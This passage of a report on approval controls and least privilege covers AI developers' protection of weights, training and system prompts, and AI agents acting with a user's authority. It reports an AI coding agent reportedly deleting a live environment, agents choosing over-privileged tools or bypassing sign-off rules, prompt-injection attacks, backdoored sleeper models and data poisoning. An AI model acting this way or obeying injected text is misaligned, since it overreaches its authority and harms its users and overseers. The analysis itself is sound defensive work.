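| Fewer requests per approver | Testers in Anthropic's study caught less as sessions went on, and comments became rarer as workloads doubled in the study by He and colleagues | Data, but neither study assigned workloads at random |
| Narrower requests | Google's experience, from Barrett and colleagues | Professional judgement |
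| Approvers judge before hearing the requester's view | Advice from hospital safety specialists | Professional judgement |
| Planted test requests | They revealed inattention in Anthropic's study and in hospital simulations | Data that they measure attention, judgement that they improve it |
| Rotating approvers | NIST's advice and banking practice | Professional judgement |

Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double-checks for higher-risk cases and providing enough time and staff to do them properly. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those double-checking the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. This seems to conflict with the recommendation, but if fewer checks caused more errors, units with no such check should have done worst, and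 they showed no clear difference from units that checked every drug. It seems more likely that units with frequent errors adopted checks for their riskiest drugs, or that some units were better at noticing and reporting errors.

Approval requests can also be too narrow. Anthropic's users refused 3% of individual prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. A plan describes a decision that a person can judge, whereas a single command may mean little without the 20 before it. Approvals probably work best when each one covers a complete action with a clear consequence, such as deleting one named database.

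A system can get an independent judgement from the approver by controlling the order in which it shows information. When Dana asks to delete orders-2019, the system might first show Eli only the database, its size and when anyone last used it, and ask whether the company still needs it. Eli would see Dana's explanation after he had answered. For a payment, the approver could type in the amount from the original invoice, and the software would compare it with the request. Both methods are slower than clicking a button, so they suit a few dangerous operations better than a long queue of requests.

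The system must recognise a planted test request and never run it, even if the approver says yes. Anthropic's vendor managed this by changing only the words on the screen. Tests should resemble what an attacker would send, since people who catch absurd requests may still miss plausible ones. A team that plants one test a month gets 12 results a year, too few to distinguish a 70% catch rate from a 90% one. Managers who punish people for failing tests may teach them to refuse everything unusual, including urgent repairs.

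Rotating approvers makes it harder to arrange favours or to know whose family to threaten. If the system picks one of ten approvers at random and one of them is an accomplice, a dishonest requester has a 10% chance of getting that person. But if the requester can withdraw and resubmit the request, the chance rises to 52% within seven attempts. The system should therefore send a resubmitted request back to the same approver and alert someone if a requester keeps withdrawing requests.

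## AI developers: who can copy weights, start training or change a model's instructions

An AI company has databases and bank transfers to protect, like any other company. It also has a few operations that other companies don't, and one person carrying them out alone could do harm far outside the company.

### Five operations and what makes each severe

Copying a model's weights is the hardest of these actions to undo, because nobody can take back the copy. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief could run the stolen model on outside computers, without the company's monitoring and filters.

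Changing the training data or the objective (the score a model is trained to maximise) is easier to hide. Nobody can read trillions of words of data or the numbers that make up the trained model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number was about the same for small models and for ones 20 times larger. Gibberish is a mild result, and it's unclear whether so few documents could plant something subtler. But in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed this behaviour, and standard safety training did not reliably remove it.

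Anthropic checked a sample of its training data and rewards against the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, the company reported that the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the check routinely. The result alone can't show whether there was nothing to find or the check missed a carefully hidden change.

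Someone who can use the weights and some of the company's chips can produce a private version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. They may not need to touch the main training run, because a short extra run, called fine-tuning, can be enough. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training, so it is easier to miss.

The system prompt is the text that a company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A change to it can affect every user within minutes. The company can restore the old text just as quickly, but by then people will have read answers the model gave under the changed prompt.

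Switching off monitoring or filters does no harm by itself, but it removes protection against other harms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of how many chats such a gap can affect before a company closes it.

| Operation | Can the company undo it? | How soon would somebody notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | No | Possibly never, unless the transfer sets off an alarm |
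| Change the training data or objective | Yes, by retraining or going back to an older version | After months, or never |
| Fine-tune a private version | Only by finding every copy | When somebody asks what the chips were doing |
| Change the system prompt | Yes, in minutes | Within hours if the change is clumsy |
| Switch off monitoring | Yes, but the missing records are gone | When somebody checks that records are still arriving |

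### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Twice in early 2025 the company said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without proper approval.

In February, users who got Grok to reveal its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, said that an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

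At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, had broken company policy and had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.

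"Circumvented" could mean several things. The review may have been only a written rule, which an employee with ordinary access could ignore. The software may have enforced review where staff normally edit the prompt, but someone with access to the live servers changed it there instead. Or a reviewer may have approved the change without reading it. xAI's promise to make unreviewed changes impossible suggests one of the first two. In either case, the system that ran Grok accepted text that no reviewer had approved, so someone with the necessary access could skip the review.

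An enforced rule would work much like the approval procedure for deleting a database. The server would load a prompt only if it came with a reviewer's signature over the exact text, and would reject a signature from the prompt's author. One engineer could still restore any earlier approved version alone, so the rule wouldn't delay an urgent repair. Prompts suit this kind of control unusually well, because a reviewer can read a few pages of plain English in minutes. (Changes to the rule itself need a second person too.)

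Publishing the prompts is a weaker safeguard. Outsiders can read the published text but can't check that the live system uses it, and the model may get instructions from other sources too. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an update to code outside the prompt that had added unintended instructions. This time the company did not say that anyone had bypassed a review. A review rule therefore has to cover every program that can add text to what the model reads. Otherwise an engineer can change the model's behaviour without editing the prompt file.

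Nearly everything known about the causes comes from xAI. No outside investigator has publicly established who made the May change, whether that person acted alone, why they did it, or what the review process involved. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, so some people suspected that the change reflected his wishes, but no public evidence shows that he asked for it or knew about it. No one outside the company has confirmed that the promised checks work. The May change came to light quickly because it was clumsy. If someone had made Grok slightly more favourable to one candidate in an election, users might have seen nothing odd in any single answer.

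### How two-party control of weights developed

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to these systems. An employee who needed access would give a business reason and ask a colleague to approve access for a limited time. Anthropic said that large technology companies already worked this way and that small AI companies could too.

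In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study of how to protect model weights. The study described 38 ways of attacking them and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should withstand.

| RAND level | Attackers that a company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
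| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's recommendations included keeping model weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to the weights. A company can't reach one of RAND's security levels just by adding an approver, because an attacker who breaks into the storage system directly doesn't need approval.

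Anthropic's plans became more specific that October. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company intended to remove permanent high-privilege access to weights and give researchers tools that didn't need direct access to them. Anyone who did need access would confirm the request on a hardware device, justify it and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

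Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to model weights, among more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wants access has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic said that this makes it less likely that a single stolen account would expose the weights.

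Anthropic's control on access to model weights combines time-limited elevation with multi-party authorisation. Anthropic did not say whether an approval covers one named operation, such as moving one model to a particular group of servers, or any use of the weights until the time runs out. Approving any use would be a weaker control.

The reported control also covers less than the 2023 proposal, which applied to training and deployment as well as the weights. In 2025 Anthropic required extra reviews for only some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, and used its own AI model to help review routine changes. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Most large organisations have some exceptions and bypasses, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it does too. But a two-party rule protects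 the weights only on the routes where it applies, and the public doesn't know how many exceptions there were or who could use them.

#### Making the weights slow to steal

Another of the May 2025 controls limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are kept. It takes advantage of how much storage a large model's weights need.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or about 8,000 gigabits. (The figures here are invented.) Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the copy takes just over nine days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, perhaps with some loss of quality, would cut the time to a little over two days.

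The limit still works if the thief has deceived an approver or controls two employees' accounts, either of which could defeat the approval system. It doesn't protect secrets that fit in a short message, such as a training method, and it fails if the thief can raise the limit or carry the data out on a disk. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

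The next step would be keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, but had put off most of the corresponding physical security work. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

#### Using a model without taking it

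An outsider can do a lot of harm with a powerful model without having its weights. The Next Web reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which for about two weeks ran through that route without the filters that block dangerous biology.

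Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes. By the company's account, nobody took any weights. Two-party control of the weights would have made no difference, because the contractors needed only permission to use a strong model with its filters off. That permission should probably require its own approval and have an expiry date.

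### Promises, practices and outside checks

A company can promise a control, report that it has one, or let somebody else confirm that it works. These claims are easy to mix up because companies often describe all three in the same document.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of May 2025, but the specific measures may change, so it could replace two-party control with something it judged equally good. Only the recommendations include security at about RAND's level 4, for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons or could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally, since a company that paused while its competitors went ahead might leave the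 world less safe.

Anthropic's older policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its recommendations now call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "They decide what is a good argument." The objection is persuasive for access controls in particular, because an auditor can test a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights, but two auditors might disagree about whether an argument is strong.

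OpenAI reported in June 2024 that access to the storage holding its research models' weights needed approval from more than one person, and that it could set access to sensitive resources to expire. Anthropic described similar controls a year later. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead matched RAND's security levels to what a model could do. It recommended level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and level 4 for one that could fully automate it. The framework specified the level of security to reach but left open whether a second person must approve anything.

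| Company | Commitment or recommendation | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep protections at least as strong as in May 2025 (2026 policy) | A second party approves each request for access to weights, and access expires (2025) |
| OpenAI | Stronger security for models with "High" capabilities (2025 framework) | More than one person approves access to stored research weights (2024) |
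| Google DeepMind | RAND's levels, matched to a model's capabilities (2025 framework) | General access controls |

Outside verification is the weakest part. In 2025 Anthropic listed several security certifications, audits of its early designs and simulated attacks by hired experts, but gave no results for the approval system. A certificate shows that an auditor examined a company's general security practices, but outsiders can't learn from it how often staff use exceptions or whether approvers ever refuse. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also promises an outside review about once a year, but says the review will cover whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

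The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which is plausible given what the companies have reported. But without published tests, outsiders can't distinguish a company that meets level 3 from one that has only bought the right equipment.

More useful evidence would be fairly easy to collect. An auditor could ask for the number of people who can request access to weights, the number of requests and refusals in the past quarter, and a list of every time someone bypassed the controls. The auditor could also ask an employee to try copying a harmless file of the same size as the weights without approval. A company could publish most of these results without helping a thief much.

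### Which insiders Anthropic's standard left out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing its new ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats they had to stop. The safeguards were supposed to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights. The previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), required protection against theft by the company's own employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was involved.

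Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has neither. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour's access would count as sophisticated.

Two-party control governs the same employees that Anthropic's standard excluded, since only people who can request access go through the approval system. Anthropic had built a control against theft by one of these employees, but the standard did not require the company to show that it was well protected against them.

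Critics objected that the group might include a large share of the technical staff, depending on what counts as a system that processes weights, and that Anthropic hadn't said how many people were in it. They also noted that the standard still covered criminal gangs, whose obvious method is to take over the account of an employee with access. If the company can't stop that employee from stealing the weights, it may not be able to stop a gang using the employee's account. Some also took the timing as a sign that Anthropic would not have met the old standard, although it could have been meeting it through temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

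Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". The standard addressed the danger of amateurs getting help with weapons. The company reasoned that theft of the weights was only a small part of this danger, because most amateurs would try to trick the public chatbot and would have no idea how to steal or run a huge model. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

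The defence is reasonable for amateurs, but it doesn't make the change minor, because employees with access are best placed to copy the weights and could sell them to someone far more capable than an amateur. The critics' point about stolen accounts is somewhat weaker. A thief with one employee's password still needs the physical key and a colleague's approval. Two-party control may therefore stop an outsider more reliably than it stops the employee, who has the key and knows which colleague approves every request.

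#### The companies that own the computers

A related dispute concerns cloud companies, whose machines hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the computers that store them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the post says this promise must cover teams at the companies that host its models. It argues that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand those teams and was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

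An Anthropic employee replied that the standard did cover people at these companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He believed the company was well protected against them, but said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail. He also pointed out that a theft by someone the standard didn't cover would still count as a security incident.

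The reply only partly resolves the disagreement. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. But if a host's own administrators can read the machines' memory, they can do so without Anthropic's approval. Only Anthropic and the host can say how many administrators could do this and whether the host requires a second person to be involved.

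### Controls that also bind the chief executive

Approval systems normally protect a company from its staff. Some researchers think an AI company also needs protection from its leaders, because a leader who secretly redirected a powerful model could gain far more than money.

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their plans. A chief executive who wanted to spy on rivals or rig an election would need many helpers, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. AI systems could eventually do much of that work, and a model trained to obey one person might not refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that a leader could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, which might spread into governments and armies as they adopted the same models.

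Ordinary approval rules offer little protection against a chief executive. The approvers usually work for the executive, who can replace them or tell them that a training change is a confidential security measure. As with large payments, at least one approver must be someone the executive can't dismiss alone. The executive's own accounts shouldn't be able to control weights, training or monitoring, and the records should go to someone the executive doesn't control.

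Anthropic accepts much of this in its recommendations for the industry. It says that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't cause a catastrophe. This would probably require limits or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on how the company itself uses its models. Anthropic recommends this but doesn't promise to do it. Its own corresponding plan is mainly to detect misuse by keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. It aims to make progress towards this by January 2027.

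Anthropic says it has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. If a leader secretly replaced an approved model with a private version, the check should detect the change. It wouldn't detect a loyalty that somebody had trained into the approved version.

The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must both approve each report on the risks of its models. The board and an outside trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies' AI. The officer's approval is a weaker check if the chief executive can replace the officer. The policy requires staff complaints about the officer to go to at least one board member, but that clause does not require the same for complaints about the chief executive. Sending the full risk reports to at least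 200 employees may be the stronger safeguard, because a leader would have to deceive or silence all of them.

#### Three objections

A company can let one person stop a model or restore an approved version without also letting that person change the model's goals. A chief executive shouldn't have to find a director before shutting down a model that is helping criminals attack hospitals. Waiting a day for approval to train a major model matters little, because the training takes months. Shared control could do more harm when a company is rushing to repair a filter that attackers have already beaten, since the repair changes how the model behaves and so it needs approval too.

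Another objection is that owners have a right to direct their company. Shareholders appoint a chief executive to make decisions, and a security officer who can block those decisions was not chosen to have that power. One answer is that the rule limits secrecy more than authority. The owners can still decide that their chatbot should favour a political party if they use a recorded process that the approvers can see. This answer is weaker where one person owns most of the company, because that person can replace the board and then the rule. Only a law or a contract with an outsider could bind such an owner.

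The hardest objection is that the second party may side with the leader. Leaders often help to choose their directors, and directors who own shares may profit from the same plan. Even a board that disagrees with the leader may be unable to act. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. This shows that a formal power to remove a leader can fail when employees and investors support the leader, although the dispute wasn't about a secret change to a model.

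An outside approver, such as an auditor or a government office, would be harder to capture this way. But it would have to learn a company's most sensitive secrets, and a government might want the model to be secretly loyal to it. It seems better to give outsiders the records and the right to raise an alarm than to make any one of them a required approver. On balance, the case for binding executives is strong for changes to a model's goals and for disabling monitoring, where the harm comes from secrecy and speed matters little. It is weaker for everyday product decisions, which a board can review afterwards.

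### What the law requires

Laws specific to advanced AI call for companies to secure their models but generally let them choose the controls.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and the machines it runs on. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, as xAI did, agree to protect against insiders as well as outside thieves. The listed measures include limiting who can access unreleased weights, requiring more than a password to verify those people's identity, and regularly reviewing who has access. These are mostly forms of least privilege, and the code does not appear to require a second person's approval. It also lets companies use other measures that achieve the same goals.

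California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law doesn't require two people to approve anything, but developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that promises two-party control in its framework could break the law by skipping it. Promising only "appropriate access controls" carries much less legal risk, which gives developers a reason to keep the wording vague.

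Anthropic published a framework in December 2025 that it says covers how it protects model weights. Its voluntary policy is a separate document, so a promise in that policy may not have the same legal force as one in the framework.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. That seems the wrong test, because nobody can reverse the theft, and injuries might come years later and be impossible to trace to it. Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, and any deliberate and malicious change to them, even if nobody is hurt.

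The security duties in both the European code and the Californian law focus mainly on weights. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 didn't need to copy or alter any weights, so a company could meet those duties and still let one employee change what its chatbot tells millions of people. Extending the rules to prompts would need some care, because companies edit prompts often and most edits are harmless. A narrow rule might require the system that runs a widely used model to block any change to the model's instructions until a second person approves it, and require the company to keep a record that an inspector could check.

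## AI agents that act with a person's authority

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. The service shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused the interruption.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes by itself, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

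Amazon blamed user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. (The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another AI tool. Amazon said that no second event had affected AWS.)

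The two accounts are compatible because the role limited what Kiro could do, and Kiro chose what to do within those limits. As Amazon says, a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix it. It isn't clear whether Kiro asked the engineer first or whether somebody had turned off that prompt. Either way, according to the Financial Times, nobody else had to approve the deletion.

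Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It did not say whether the reviewer approves a particular change or only the engineer's access. If the reviewer approves only access, an agent could still pick a destructive method afterward.

### How an agent gets past a sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. This is the easiest way to set up an agent, because the agent can use the developer's existing login, but it can give the agent far more authority than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a widely used type of token. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can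 make changes, in every repository its user can reach.

An AI agent that inherits a person's authority can bypass a rule that a second person must approve changes. Suppose Dana's company enforces this rule in its release software. Her role also lets her log in to the servers directly for urgent repairs, but she knows not to do this for ordinary work. An agent running under her login can use both routes but may not have been told about this restriction. If the release software returns an error, the agent may try the direct login. The server then accepts Dana's credentials and runs the agent's commands, and no colleague is asked to approve the change.

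Giving the agent its own account fixes part of this, because the company can then deny it the direct route. But it also creates another way round the rule. If Dana tells the agent what change to propose and then approves it from her own account, the software counts two parties, although only one person has agreed to the change.

An agent can also have more authority than the person using it. A billing agent with access to the whole finance database might answer a junior clerk's question about the directors' salaries, which the clerk has no right to see. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system has to check whose authority the agent is using and for what task, because a valid credential doesn't establish either.

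### How an agent differs from a human user

An agent can make a hundred changes before a colleague has read the first one, so people detect and repair harmful changes late. Limits on the rate of changes therefore matter more for agents than for people.

A company can also run many copies of one agent. Because the copies share a model, a misleading document may well lead them all to make the same mistake, whereas it is unlikely to fool all of a hundred employees with different habits and suspicions.

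Agents are also unusually easy to mislead, because they receive both instructions and data as text. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a program's output, and the agent may follow them. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a trip to Paris. A compromised flight-search service returns a note telling the agent to pay $500 to the attacker. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, since the attacker has no right to spend the user's money but uses the user's authority to do so. The GitHub token poses the same risk. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository could get an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

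AI agents are easier than employees to restrict in one way. An agent's task usually arrives as written text before it starts work, so software can use that text to determine which permissions the agent needs. Employees often learn what to do from conversations or long experience, which an access system has no way to read.

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope at leading laboratories. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to respect limits that no other system enforces.

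### Five levels at which to narrow privilege

Suppose Dana asks an agent to correct the March billing report, which counts one customer's refund twice. If the agent has all of Dana's permissions, it could rebuild the billing database to fix that one line. The company can narrow the agent's privileges at five levels.

| Level | Limit for this task | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent gets one tool for looking up invoices and one for editing reports | Running any command it likes on the database |
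| Call | The system checks every use of a tool, and allows one edit | Rewriting the report again and again |
| Argument | The report must be the one for March, and the invoices must belong to the customer with the refund | Changing April's report or looking up other customers |
| Data returned | A lookup returns invoice numbers, dates and amounts | Seeing card numbers or home addresses |
| Delegation | A second agent that checks exchange rates can read the rate table for ten minutes | Handing the editing tool to the second agent |

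Most of these limits apply the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975, to units smaller than a login. The simplest measure is choosing which tools the agent can use, but limits on arguments matter most for general tools such as "run a database query", because allowing only that tool still restricts the agent very little. Surapani and colleagues favour checking each call as the agent makes it, because a login at the start of the job can't be used to predict what the agent will try an hour later.

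Zhang and colleagues focus on limiting the data an agent receives. In their design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal details and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent gets only the details the task needs, and the system deletes it afterwards. An attacker who takes it over with a hidden instruction gets little data and loses control when the task ends. Limiting the data can also keep the instruction from reaching the agent. If the invoice lookup leaves out the free-text notes field, for example, an attacker can't use that field to give the agent instructions.

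A sequence of permitted calls can still add up to something nobody would have permitted. An agent that may look up any one customer at a time can copy a list of 10,000 customers in 10,000 calls. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that limits on such totals are one of the two main gaps in current systems. (The other is enforcement while the agent is running.)

International guidance that followed a May 2026 meeting on AI safety in Singapore takes a similar approach to least privilege. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of the leading AI companies. The guidance calls for giving an agent only the capabilities that its current task and context require, and changing them as the task changes. An agent that needs more should get explicit authorisation instead of relying on broad permissions that the company gave it at setup.

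Under the guidance, developers should tie permissions to the task instead of to the agent's lasting identity. The organisation that deploys the agent should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and should not give the agent excessive access to the machine it runs on. Cloud providers should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. The advice is sensible, but the guidance acknowledges that least privilege for agents is not yet an enforceable regulation. It also doesn't settle how to work out the right permissions for thousands of different tasks a day.

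### Working out the permissions from the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model can predict which permissions an agent needs for a given request. Noyan, an independent researcher, used 600 written requests to agents in six departments of an invented company. Each request had a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

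Noyan gave each permission 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. The test compared three ways of granting permissions:

| Method | Points left per request, on average | Share of the 31 points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Give every agent everything | 31 | 0% |
| Limit each agent to its department's permissions | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Also limit it to the permissions predicted for the task | 4.85 | 84.4% |

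Only about 0.5 of the remaining 4.85 was more than the tasks needed. Starting from 31 makes the reduction look larger, because few companies would give every agent every permission. But the prediction also removed 78% of what remained after the department limits, which is still a large reduction.

The main weakness of the measure is that removing any permission counts as an improvement, even if the task needed it. Under the combined limits, 23% of requests lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of requests to lose a needed permission and a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten granted permissions are necessary. None of the settings met both conditions. At the 23% rate, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would have about 230 interrupted tasks to sort out, and its staff would soon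 want the old permissions back.

The requests were also invented, and none was designed to fool the software. Noyan accepts that the software will grant too much access if an attacker has altered the task description. One precaution is to compute the permissions from Dana's original request before the agent opens any outside document.

### Choosing a powerful tool when a narrow one would do

Even with sensible limits, an agent often has several permitted ways to do a job. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) that 6 of 11 AI agents each chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of 544 scenarios.

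In each scenario, Yang and colleagues gave the agent a task and six simulated tools, three narrow and three powerful. Any one of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the personnel system's ordinary form or write directly to the database, skipping the usual checks. The first attempt with each narrow tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a failure if it used a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones.

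The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Agents seldom started with a powerful tool and mostly turned to one after an error. GPT-5.2 turned to one in 53 scenarios, but only 5 times as its first choice and 35 times after two narrow tools had failed. General safety training did not reliably help, since training two models to refuse harmful requests lowered one's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised the other's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically on least privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

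These were simulations, and every scenario included powerful tools that the agent didn't need, which may be less common in real work. The exact rates also changed when the scenarios were rerun. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 scenarios again on eight models, seven of which had been in the original study. Four of those seven had exceeded 30% the first time, but only two did in the rerun. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, though the five largest models kept the same order.

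The rerun also showed that the original measure is lenient. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after all three narrow tools have failed once, even though each narrow tool would have worked on a second try. Kimi K2.5 scored 18% on the original measure but used a powerful tool in 87% of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in 8%, but it finished 20% of its tasks because it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. A security team would want it to stop there, though the person waiting for the work might want it to continue.

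Parkinson and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would choose better if each tool's description stated how much privilege it carried. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer least privilege did more. Qwen3.5-397B finished 51% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19%. Both measures are cheap and worth having, but a company that can't afford a single use of a dangerous tool has to block it. (The researchers used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels but didn't test it as an agent, so newer models may behave differently.)

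### Agents that approve access, and permissions that combine

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two dangers, gatekeeping and composition, that reviewing one agent's permissions at a time can miss. A gatekeeping agent can't open sensitive data itself but can approve access for others. Composition means that an agent's real reach includes what it can get other agents to do.

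Suppose a company has three agents:

- The support agent reads customers' emails and writes tickets.
- The access agent reads tickets and staff records, and grants temporary access to databases.
- The reporting agent reads tickets and whatever databases it has access to, and emails summaries to outside partners.

Suppose a company has a support agent, an access agent and a reporting agent, each with a reasonable set of permissions. An attacker sends the support address an email with hidden instructions. The support agent copies them into a ticket, the access agent gives the reporting agent access to the customer database, and the reporting agent emails the contents to the attacker, all without any agent exceeding its own permissions.

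Parisel proposes drawing a map of which agents can influence which others. Two agents need a point of contact, either because one can write something that the other reads or because they can exchange messages. The map then shows an arrow between them if their combined permissions span a large enough distance within the company. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

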